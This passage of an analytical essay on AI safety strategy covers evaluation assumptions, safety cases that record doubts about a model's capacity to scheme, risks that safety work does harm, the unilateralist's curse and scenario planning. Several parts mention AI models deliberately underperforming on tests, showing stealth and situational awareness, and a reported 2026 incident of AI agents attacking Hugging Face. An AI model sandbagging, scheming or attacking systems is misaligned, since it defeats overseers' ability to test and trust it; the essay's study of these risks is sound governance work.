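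Barnett and Thiergart think these assumptions may be defensible when the worry is human misuse. Evaluators then have to think of the methods a criminal would, and they can test a version without safety training while the public gets only monitored access. The assumptions are much harder to defend for an AI system acting on its own, which might find methods no human would consider or deliberately do badly on the test.

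Developers also want to know whether a future model will be dangerous before they create it, so they look for precursors, abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. This approach depends on seven assumptions. Evaluators must foresee how future models could cause harm. The precursors must be necessary for the dangerous abilities, the proxy tasks must measure the precursors, and evaluators must be able to get models to show them. Going from a precursor to a dangerous ability must take enough extra computing power that someone notices the precursor in time. Evaluators must also track everything that improves models, and use that information to forecast accurately. Barnett and Thiergart think the tracking may be feasible if developers report honestly, but that nobody can yet show that the gap in computing power is large enough, or even that it exists.

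They propose that any regulation based on evaluations should require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. They say development should stop if the tests reveal an unacceptable danger or if the justifications are inadequate. For high-risk systems, they want the assumptions to hold with "very high probability". This is demanding because small doubts about each assumption add up. A regulator that is 90 per cent sure of each of the seven assumptions, and treats them as independent, should be only 48 per cent sure that all seven hold. To be 95 per cent sure of all seven, it would have to be more than 99 per cent sure of each.

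Barnett and Thiergart believe that nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions, so a strict version of their rule would have stopped frontier development when they wrote. Someone who thinks imperfect tests are a reasonable basis for release will reject that part. The disclosure requirement is easier to accept, since it takes little work and lets a regulator see what a reassuring result depends on. If two developers both report that their models are safe, the regulator could see that both results depend on the assumption that the models were not deliberately underperforming.

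Developers have since published some reasoning of this kind. In 2025 Google DeepMind produced a safety case for Gemini 2.5, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, and acknowledged unresolved doubts. But *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) reported that developers still did not provide safety cases their customers could build on. It recommended that developers supply the explicit assumptions under which a safety claim holds. This is close to the disclosure Barnett and Thiergart wanted, but it is advice to companies, not a condition for continuing development.

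### How safety cases record doubts

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its writers can record their doubts as defeaters, which are reasons to think that a claim is false or that the evidence does not support it. Barrett and colleagues tried this on a fictional company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. A team of four spent twelve weeks playing the safety experts and decision-makers.

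The team first tried to reuse Google DeepMind's safety case, but it was based on the assumption that the model would be used inside Google, where Google's own staff and systems oversee it. A customer gets the model without that oversight. The case also addressed severe harm, which its reviewers took to mean more than a billion dollars, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below ten million dollars.

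The team listed 18 defeaters for the revised case, noting the claim each one attacks, its severity and whether anyone has answered it. Eleven concern the argument that the model is incapable of scheming, four concern RobotCorp's controls, and three concern the overall argument. One defeater, which the team rated as high severity, is that two central claims, about the model's stealth and its awareness of its situation, rely on the same kind of proxy test. If that kind of test is misleading, both claims fail.

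Recording the severity and status of each doubt helps a company decide what to do about it. RobotCorp could define a vague term, or run a broader test where one was too narrow. But the team judged that no further evidence could settle whether employees would change their behaviour in unforeseen ways as they kept using the agent. The original plan was to deploy the agent throughout the company. After reviewing the doubts, the team narrowed the proposed use to product development and changed the decision to whether RobotCorp should invest in better controls and more evidence.

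A list of defeaters can become out of date, so the safety case covers only three months, and RobotCorp must repeat the validation if it adopts a new version of the model. A list can also look complete because whoever wrote it left out awkward facts. Barrett and colleagues therefore want the decision-maker to record which parts of the case they do not understand and whether the decision depends on them. A decision-maker who feels uneasy about a case that seems coherent should look for what is missing.

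The trial shows that a small team can find and record doubts, and that doing so can change a decision on paper. But RobotCorp had no launch date or investors, and the team had no real evidence about the new controls. A company under commercial pressure might record the same 18 doubts and still deploy the agent.

Barrett and colleagues expect that developers will soon be unable to argue that their most capable models cannot scheme. They cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and showed stealth and awareness of their situation. A developer could instead argue that its model is aligned and so would cause no harm wherever a customer used it, but they know of no safety case that makes that argument. For now, customers have to design their own controls and show that those controls work.

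## The risk that safety work does harm

Informed people can disagree about whether an AI safety project will lower the risk of catastrophe or raise it. By contrast, an evaluator of a bednet programme may not know whether it will prevent ten deaths or a hundred, but can be fairly confident that it won't spread malaria.

Suppose a project has a 30 per cent chance of cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.10 percentage points, a 10 per cent chance of raising it by 0.20 points, and otherwise no effect. The expected benefit is 0.03 points (0.30 × 0.10) and the expected harm is 0.02 points (0.10 × 0.20), so on average the project cuts the risk by 0.01 points. If the chance of harm is 15 per cent, the expected harm rises to 0.03 points and the average effect is zero. Hardly anyone can tell a 10 per cent chance of this kind from a 15 per cent one, so two careful reviewers could agree about everything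 else and still disagree about whether the project should go ahead.

A donor who overestimates a harmless project wastes money, but expanding a harmful project increases the damage it does. Investigating the possible harm can be worth more than the project itself. If the donor in the example could learn the outcome beforehand and cancel the project if it would be bad, the expected cut would rise from 0.01 points to 0.03.

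### Research and training that make AI more capable

Companies train models to give answers that people prefer, partly so that the models behave as intended. People also prefer clever answers, so the same training may reward general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined models' results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score, then checked whether models with higher scores also did better on safety benchmarks.

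Across 26 chat models, the capability score correlated at 78.7 per cent with MT-Bench, which marks conversations for how well they match human preferences, and at 62.1 per cent with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, so these two "alignment" tests measured general ability about as well as an ordinary capability test.

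This is only indirect evidence that safety research speeds up AI. Training a larger model would produce the same pattern without any safety research, and the models are from 2024 or earlier. Ren and colleagues also cite methods that made models harder to attack without necessarily making them more capable. Their more useful finding for a research group is that people are bad at predicting which safety benchmarks will track capability. A group can check whether its method also increases capability by running capability tests on models with and without the method.

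Researchers sometimes reply that a company would have discovered a commercially useful technique anyway. This is often plausible, and if so, the harm is limited to the effects of having the technique months earlier. But the benefit is limited in the same way, so a researcher who uses this defence can't also claim full credit for making models safer.

Training programmes can also do harm, because people who learn to test and steer large models can use the same skills to help build them, as some MATS alumni at frontier labs may be doing. If a programme adds thirty people to safety research and ten to capabilities research, it does good overall only if the average capabilities researcher does less than three times as much harm as the average safety researcher does good. The best reply is that the lab might otherwise have hired someone nearly as good, as is also true of safety jobs, so the harm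 may be small unless the graduate's skills are scarce.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

The most disputed case is a grant of 30 million dollars over three years that the funder Open Philanthropy recommended in March 2017 for OpenAI, then a non-profit. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was to join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work jointly with another board member. Open Philanthropy wrote in *OpenAI General Support* (2017) that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", more than on what OpenAI would do with the money. It thought that if AI capable of transforming society arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably influence the outcome far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

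Critics say the money may have helped OpenAI build powerful systems sooner, and that the endorsement made the company look trustworthy and encouraged people worried about AI to work there. They also doubt that the board seat achieved much. Karnofsky later left the board. In 2023 the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days.

In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, an online discussion, one participant defends the grant. After rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, the participant concluded that OpenAI would almost certainly have started without it, but would probably have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit arm before 2019. If so, the grant may even have delayed OpenAI's shift to a commercial model.

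Another participant objected that ambitious AI research is like drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs 1 million dollars and has a 1 per cent chance of producing an impressive model. On those figures, 30 million dollars gives a laboratory with no other money a 26 per cent chance of success. If the laboratory can already afford 500 draws, the same 30 million dollars raises its chance by less than 0.2 percentage points. OpenAI's original funders had promised up to 1 billion dollars, so the harm from the money depends largely on how much of that OpenAI could have collected.

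The defence is fairly convincing about the money but doesn't address the endorsement, whose effect on recruitment nobody seems to have measured. The benefits are equally hard to establish. The defender said Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but admitted that it is hard to show what any one board member changed. Nine years later, people can still reasonably disagree about whether the grant did good or harm.

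### False assurance and safety-washing

Safety-washing means presenting work as progress on safety when it does little for safety in particular. For example, a company could train a larger model, get a higher score on MT-Bench and announce that the model was better aligned. Ren and colleagues show that this would be easy to do, but they do not count how many companies have done it.

A test designed in good faith can also do harm if people rely on it too much. Suppose that 10 in every 100 models are dangerous, and that close monitoring prevents harm from 6 of them. The other 4 cause harm. A new test catches half of the dangerous models before release, and the other 5 pass. If the developer keeps the monitoring and it works equally well on those 5, only 2 cause harm. If the developer drops the monitoring because the models passed, all 5 cause harm, which is worse than having no test.

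Claude Sonnet 4.5's misleading score of zero for misaligned behaviour could have given false assurance of this kind, but Anthropic's own researchers found the flaw. This supports the evaluators' usual reply that the remedy for a misleading test is a better test. However, a better test helps only if the developer hasn't already removed the other protections. This is another reason for evaluators to state their assumptions, including which safeguards they expect to stay in place.

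### Dependence on one company

The field may also have concentrated too many of its people in one company. *Have we already lost?* (2026), an essay on the state of AI safety, claims that Anthropic now takes a majority of the field's talent, weighted by ability, while in 2024 it took the largest share but not a majority. This is a personal judgement, and the essay gives no figures for it. The essay accepts that the concentration may be necessary if the best plan is for a careful company to lead, because a leader can use safer but less competitive methods. But if Anthropic is wrong about an important question, or lets profit and status distort its thinking, much of the field may make the same mistake.

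Commenters called this an exaggeration and pointed to the many organisations outside Anthropic. One thought the claim was false for governance, public opinion and policy, but plausible for technical work. Another said technical researchers are drawn to the big companies because many of the behaviours that worry them do not appear in small models, and because the companies publish some results late or not at all.

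Funders have ties to Anthropic too. Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife Cari Tuna provides most of Open Philanthropy's money, invested in Anthropic in 2021. Forbes India put the couple's stake at about 500 million dollars in November 2025. An Open Philanthropy grantee that criticises Anthropic is criticising a company in which its funder's main donors have had a large stake, whether or not anyone at Open Philanthropy would mind.

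### Polarisation

Concentrating safety researchers at Anthropic also creates a political risk. *Have we already lost?* reports that the current US administration explicitly opposes "AI safety", and that some of its members consider the whole field an attempt by Anthropic to get rules written in its favour. The essay calls this a conspiracy theory, but the accusation is easier to believe when so many safety researchers work for the company. Any quarrel between the government and Anthropic then becomes a problem for groups that have nothing to do with it.

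Safety advocates can do harm by taking political sides. The essay describes the administration as stupid and corrupt, and a commenter replied that nobody can solve a national problem if half the voters think the people calling for a solution hate them. The commenter suggested that Anthropic could have gained credibility on the right by publicly tackling evidence of racial bias in language models. Another reader answered that criticising an administration is different from insulting its voters. That is true, but some voters may still take the criticism as an insult.

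It is hard to say how much of the hostility safety advocates caused, because companies that stand to lose from regulation would have lobbied against it even if the advocates had been more polite. The field also doesn't clearly belong to one party. Transformer quotes a former Biden official who told Politico that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as close to the Democratic left, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". The movement has avoided becoming partisan, but both sides distrust it and it has few allies.

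### The attack of April 2026

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texas man, who faces charges including attempted murder. According to SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026), investigators found a document on him that referred to humanity's "impending extinction". ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported in July that a judge had set a date for his preliminary hearing.

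PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the violence and said that the suspect had posted 34 messages in the group's public forum over about two years, had no role in the group and had attended none of its events. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one. They banned him after the attack. A moderator also began deleting his messages, as the group normally does when it bans someone, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

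He had also joined the forum of Stop AI, a smaller group that uses civil disobedience, and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). Stop AI said he stopped posting after someone told him it would. Earlier, one of the group's founders had disappeared after allegedly assaulting a colleague in an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff to shelter in its offices after callers told police he had threatened to murder people there. Stop AI says it removed both its founders that year. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, had previously expelled them from PauseAI for wanting to break the law.

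Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these groups, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that want regulation with people who want to destroy technology. He thought ignoring people's concerns could push a few of them towards violence. PauseAI similarly argued that without peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint.

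The document that police found gives some support to Weiss-Blatt, since it suggests that the suspect took the idea of extinction seriously. But it can't show whether he got the idea from campaigners or would have been less dangerous without them. PauseAI's argument also has a weakness, because two years in its forum evidently did not give him a peaceful outlet. One attack can't settle whether campaign groups increase or reduce the number of violent people.

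The reaction also went beyond a backlash. Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", SFist reported, but he called fear of AI justified and welcomed good-faith criticism. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk and is PauseAI's largest single funder, also condemned the violence, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). Transformer found social media users outside the field celebrating the attack. Campaigners therefore have to worry about both people who admire the violence and opponents who use it to discredit them.

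### Why well-meaning actors together do too much

Suppose several organisations each decide alone whether to publish the same risky finding or fund the same doubtful project. Even if all of them are unbiased and want only the common good, one is likely to be too optimistic, and its decision is enough for the finding to be published or the project funded. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named and modelled this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

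In the model, an action has a true value V, which nobody knows. Each of N actors makes an estimate equal to V plus an independent random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Let F(d) be the probability that an error is no larger than d. If the action is harmful, so that V is below zero, the probability that one actor wrongly judges it good is p = 1 − F(−V). The probability that at least one of them does so is:

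P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor takes the harmful action about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one actor takes it is about 50 per cent with four actors and 58 per cent with five. The risk rises because each additional actor is another chance for an error, even if no actor is more reckless than before.

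An actor who understands this should require a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it. If the true values of possible actions are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two actors should act only when their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only when it is above 1. Actors who can talk to each other could instead share their evidence or vote. A funder considering a project should at least ask whether other funders have declined it, because it may be the most optimistic of several funders.

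The same mathematics applies in reverse when any one actor can block something. If a halt to AI development needs every major developer to agree, the developer that values a halt least decides whether it happens. This is a problem for PauseAI's plan, because each extra country or company that must join adds another chance of refusal, even if none is acting selfishly.

The model assumes independent errors and shared values, and AI safety groups often have neither. If all five actors read the same authors and make the same mistake, the chance of a harmful action falls back to 16 per cent, but a vote would not prevent the action in those cases. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, did not wait for general agreement, and that people already face strong pressure to conform.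 Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history overall, though they suspect that people remember lone actors' successes better than their failures.

A commenter on the essay suggested a compromise: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." This is good advice for actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing a dangerous method. It is less useful for a small experiment that its organisers can stop, where waiting for agreement may do more harm than a mistake would.

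### The risk of doing nothing

An organisation that refuses every project with a possible downside also affects the outcome. In the example at the start of this section, a group that declined the project because of its 10 per cent chance of harm would leave the risk of catastrophe 0.01 points higher on average. Other people will go on building AI. A funder that had refused OpenAI a grant in 2017 would have avoided responsibility for what followed, but would have had no seat on the board.

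Delay can also make later action worse. Tuna told Forbes India that early accidents led the United States to regulate nuclear power almost out of existence, and that more thoughtful rules beforehand might have prevented the accidents and left more room for innovation. Someone who accepts the comparison should want AI rules early, even if the first ones are imperfect.

The argument that inaction also does harm can be used to justify almost anything. For example, a developer can say that if it doesn't build a dangerous system, someone worse will. The harm counts in favour of a particular project only if it would result from not doing that project, after allowing for what others would do and what else the same people could do with their time. An organisation with a safer way to reach the same goal loses little by refusing the risky one.

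### Rules against doing harm

Conflict-of-interest rules address the danger that people approve a harmful project because of a personal tie. Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers. It also disclosed that both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the two leading organisations of their kind "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", so the disclosure let outsiders see that some of this advice came from people with an interest in the answer.

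Open Philanthropy stopped routinely publishing such ties that August. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that some disclosures "seemed to unnecessarily infringe on the privacy of our staff and grantees", but leaves open publishing them when this would help others to learn. Privacy is a real concern when a disclosure covers someone's engagement or housemates. But since the change, outsiders usually can't tell whether a grant involves such a tie, and must trust the funder to manage it internally.

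Organisations can also remove the conflict or keep the person out of the decision. Tuna and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", Tuna told Forbes India. Any profit now goes to philanthropy, so they no longer gain personally, although they still have more to give if Anthropic does well. Christiano has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. The foundation's announcement provides for him to recuse himself because of his role as a senior technical adviser.

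Outside review works best when the reviewers have nothing to gain. Before making its 2017 grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy consulted safety organisations and AI laboratories as well as its advisers. OpenAI's staff also reviewed Open Philanthropy's explanation of the grant before publication. That is a sensible way to check facts, but it isn't an independent review of whether the grant might do harm.

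Biologists offer a useful precedent for publication rules. After two studies that some people thought could help in making biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and seek outside advice. Bostrom and colleagues point out that such an agreement can work against the unilateralist's curse even without legal force, because an author refused by one journal can't simply go to the next. In 1974 American microbiologists went further and paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they agreed on safety guidelines the following year. AI safety groups could likewise agree to consult one another before publishing a method that might make models more dangerous, since a rule that only one group follows would leave the others free to publish.

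Campaign groups mostly manage this risk by ruling out certain tactics and turning away certain people. PauseAI prohibits violence and rejects civil disobedience that breaks the law, and Elmore told Goldman that the group vets its volunteers and tightly controls its message. These rules cover people who want a role in the group, but they have much less effect on someone who only reads and posts in a public forum, as the April attack showed.

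Conditions for stopping are harder to write, because an organisation has to decide in advance what would count as failure. Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews of the OpenAI grant every year and a fuller one before any renewal. It would then ask whether OpenAI seemed to be "a significant positive force" for reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping to make it one. Those are the right questions, but a funder that likes its grantee can usually find reasons to answer yes. The published case for the grant named no event that would end it early. Specific events, such as OpenAI creating a for-profit arm or Open Philanthropy losing its board seat, would have been easier to check than those questions and harder to explain away.

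## Scenario planning when forecasts disagree

An AI safety organisation's plan usually depends on when highly capable systems will arrive and how dangerous they will be. Forecasters disagree by decades about the timing and even more widely about the danger, and their past accuracy doesn't show whom to believe, so the organisation can't reliably identify the likeliest future and plan for it. Scenario planning is a way to choose a strategy despite this disagreement. Planners describe several plausible futures and work out how a strategy would do in each.

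### Why forecasts do not settle strategy

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who disagree about threats to humanity could persuade each other. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October with 169 participants. Some were experts on dangers such as AI and nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They discussed their forecasts in teams and could win money for persuading others.

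The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster a 1 per cent chance. The groups were furthest apart on AI. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38 per cent.

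Participants did not reach agreement after four months of discussion. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants may have been looking for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier when forecasts can't be proved wrong for decades. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

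Some participants blamed the format. They had to argue through written comments with mostly anonymous teammates, and one said they often waited more than a week for a reply. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual group, since 42 per cent had attended an effective altruism meetup. A better-run debate among different experts might have changed more minds.

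The wording of a question can also change the answer. In a related survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk that were nearly a million times lower when the question used odds instead of percentages. Experts are probably less suggestible, but Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, quotes the organisers of a large survey of AI researchers, who warned that their respondents' answers also depended on the phrasing.

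By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated progress in AI. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across four such AI results, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

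This does not settle the argument in the experts' favour, because both groups had also been too optimistic about green technology and were about equally accurate across all the questions. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extends the current trend. The more accurate participants did not lean towards any particular view about long-term risk. It is reasonable to trust the experts somewhat more on the speed of AI progress, but predicting a test score is very different from predicting whether AI will kill everyone.

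An older tournament also produced weak results. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a forecasting website. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. On its scale, a forecaster who treats every answer in the allowed range as equally likely scores zero. Metaculus's combined forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. They underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

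Prieto doubted that some of these measures were very informative about AI, and noted that most of the questions resolved before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Metaculus's own review of 152 AI questions found that forecasts were significantly better than chance, but worse than on other subjects. Forecasts of AI progress therefore contain some information, but not enough for an organisation to base its whole plan on one date.

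More recent forecasts still differ by decades. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from 2026, the median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If the panel does agree before 2100, the median expert expects it to do so in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Including the 20 per cent chance that it does not agree before 2100, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40 per cent rather than 50.

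Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group who gave much earlier dates. Half of them expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030, and 90 per cent expected it by 2040. They defined it as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, apparently including physical work. This is harder to achieve than the institute's AGI, so the definitions can't explain why their date is 20 years earlier. The choice of people probably explains some of the gap. Many were fairly new to AI, and three-quarters gave more than a 10 per cent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

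A research group that starts a six-year project in 2026 will finish in 2032. That is 18 years before the median date for AGI in one set of forecasts and two years after it in the other. The group could move its estimate towards the earlier date, because the Forecasting Research Institute's panel has recently underestimated AI progress. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to solve 14 per cent of the problems on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. But this doesn't show how much earlier AGI will come, since competitive programming is a small part of what professionals do.

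People who disagree about probabilities may still agree about what to do. The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different catastrophic risks. Both groups gave the largest share to AI, although the superforecasters thought AI was much less dangerous than the experts did.

### From one parameter to a grid

Scenario planners first choose strategic parameters, which are features of the world that the right strategy depends on, and give each a few possible values. Each combination of values is a scenario. The planners discard the self-contradictory ones and test their strategy in the rest. To judge the results, they need to know which catastrophe they are trying to prevent, or what a good outcome would look like.

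Convergence Analysis points out that a parameter can be fixed for one organisation and adjustable for another. For example, a fellowship has to accept international safety standards as they are, but a government can help write them. A planner should therefore build scenarios mainly from things the organisation can't control, and treat what it can control as part of the strategy.

The simplest exercises vary one parameter. Antonin Korinek, an economist, considered three timelines: business as usual, AGI in about 20 years and AGI in about five. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* instead varied how difficult it is to make AI safe, with optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. Anthropic planned to develop better techniques for making AI systems safer and better ways to tell how safe they are, and expected both to be useful in all three scenarios.

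| Difficulty | Purpose of better safety techniques | Purpose of better tests |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Help developers train beneficial systems | Demonstrate that the systems are safe |
| Intermediate | Possibly the means of avoiding a catastrophe | Keep the risk low, for which they are essential |
| Pessimistic | Indicate by their failure that the problem is insoluble | Convince other people of this |

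An advantage of the plan is that Anthropic could start work without knowing how hard the problem was. But Anthropic may have trouble telling the intermediate level from the pessimistic one, because a hard problem and an insoluble one both produce years of failed attempts. It would need to say beforehand how much failure would convince it that the problem is insoluble. At the pessimistic level, the plan also depends on other developers believing the evidence and stopping, and better tests can't make them do that.

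A common method takes two extreme values for each of two parameters, which gives four scenarios in a 2-by-2 grid. Planners can also use intermediate values. For example, Convergence Analysis combines Korinek's three timelines with Anthropic's three levels in a grid of nine scenarios. The entries below illustrate the use of such a grid with judgements about an invented fellowship. It trains safety researchers, who need about four years of experience before they can lead a project.

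| | Business as usual | AGI in about 20 years | AGI in about 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimistic** | Little catastrophic risk for graduates to reduce | Existing methods suffice, so graduates add little | Existing methods suffice, and developers mainly need staff to apply them |
| **Intermediate** | Graduates improve the safety of ordinary products | Graduates have time to lead research and train others | Few graduates lead projects before AGI arrives |
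| **Pessimistic** | Graduates learn slowly that the problem may be insoluble | Graduates can gather evidence in time for a halt | Campaigners need evidence before most graduates can supply it |

The fellowship achieves most in the middle column, under the intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. Its staff can now see that they are betting that AGI is neither very near nor very far away. They could reduce this risk by also accepting experienced researchers from other fields, who could lead projects sooner.

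A grid also reveals effects that planners would miss if they considered each parameter separately. Someone might prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five, because that would leave more time for safety research. But Convergence Analysis notes that if alignment turns out to be easy, the same person might want the benefits of AI sooner. Planners therefore can't decide which date is better without considering how hard alignment is.

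Convergence Analysis thinks that people can reason directly about combinations of roughly four to six parameters at most, depending on how many values each can take. Hua and Belfield reached that limit with five parameters when they studied whether the European Union could enforce competition law as AI develops. They gave three values each to the most important input (algorithms, computing power or data), the speed of development, the capability of the systems and the number of developers. The fifth parameter had six values and described whether the developers are companies or states and whether they compete or cooperate. Together, the five parameters produce 486 scenarios.

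Hua and Belfield examined the law under each parameter separately, so they considered only 18 values (3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 6) instead of all 486 combinations. This made the study manageable, but it can miss combinations that cause more trouble than either part alone. For example, a regulator may be able to deal with a dominant company if AI develops slowly, or with fast development if there are many companies. But if one company dominates and development is fast, its position may become impossible to reverse before an investigation ends.

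### Fifteen million scenarios

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) used 14 parameters, including the pace of the transition to advanced AI, which region leads, how widely the technology spreads and how strong international governance is. Four parameters had four possible values and ten had three, giving 4⁴ × 3¹⁰, or 15,116,544, combinations. Spending one minute on each would take almost 29 years without a break.

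Kilian and colleagues used general morphological analysis, a method that compares pairs of values instead of whole scenarios. Planners list every value along both sides of a table and consider each pair. If two values can't occur together, they can discard every scenario that contains both. For example, they might decide that AI can't improve very suddenly and still have low capability. Each of those parameters has four values, so ruling out this pair would remove a sixteenth of the scenarios, or 944,784. A few dozen of these judgements can eliminate most of the scenarios.

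The study's team adapted this method by first asking people from universities, AI companies, think tanks and online forums to rate how likely each value was and how much it would affect security and stability. It received 79 sets of ratings for likelihood and 42 for impact. The team then removed inconsistent pairs and averaged the ratings of the two values in each remaining pair. An algorithm grouped pairs with similar scores, and the team wrote a story for each group.

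The four stories run from low to high impact. In "Balancing Act", countries turn inward, advanced AI is more than 40 years away and cyberattacks are the main danger. In "Accelerating Change", powerful companies develop AI faster than institutions can adapt. In "Shadow Intelligent Networks", many limited systems become generally capable by communicating with each other, and people may lose control of the network. "Emergence" describes an arms race in which a non-Western country makes a sudden leap within 20 years. Participants thought this story was the least likely of the four but the most dangerous.

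Kilian and colleagues could have sorted the 15 million futures into two groups or ten instead of four, because the algorithm lets its users choose the number. The result therefore doesn't show that the futures naturally fall into four types. The step meant to remove inconsistent pairs also seems to have removed few of them. The study has 1,120 pairs after this step, but the values it lists can form only 1,035 different pairs, so it must have counted some more than once.

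More seriously, averaging the ratings of two likely values can hide that they rarely occur together. For example, participants gave human-level AI a likelihood of 51 per cent and a competitive transition 55 per cent, and the study averaged these to give the pair 53 per cent. If the two ratings were independent probabilities, the chance of both would be 28 per cent. The ratings are better read as a rough measure of what participants found plausible in 2022 than as probabilities, since those for the three possible timelines add up to 151 per cent.

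*Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, by Clarke and colleagues, maps how 26 parameters affect the chance of an existential catastrophe, either directly or through one another, and breaks each parameter into smaller parts. A planner can represent a strategy as a change to one parameter and follow its effects through the map to the chance of catastrophe. Kilian and colleagues instead produce four scenarios, and a planner still has to work out what a strategy would do in them.

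Convergence Analysis warns that such a map takes a lot of work to build and is fragile. If one important arrow is missing, the map can make a useless strategy look effective. This is a form of the structural uncertainty that affected Carlsmith's estimate. Causal maps are therefore most useful for finding where two people disagree. If one thinks better security at AI companies would slow a race and the other thinks it would make no difference, they can look for the arrow that only one of them would draw.

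### The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote scenarios for policymakers between August 2024 and April 2025. CFG says it began with 25 parameters and kept nine that were as causally independent as possible. It left out public backlash because backlash would matter mainly by making companies slow down or governments sign a treaty, both of which affect other parameters. It left out job losses because they would depend largely on how capable AI agents become.

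Each of the nine parameters is a yes-or-no question with a fairly precise threshold. For example, CFG asks whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, and whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have agreed to binding limits on development. The nine questions have 512 (2⁹) possible sets of answers.

CFG discarded sets of answers that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, it decided that the United States and China would not start an AI arms race unless AI could already speed up AI research. Ruling out that pair of answers removes 128 scenarios, a quarter of the total. This judgement is questionable because CFG defines an arms race partly by large government projects, which governments could launch because they expect AI to become decisive.

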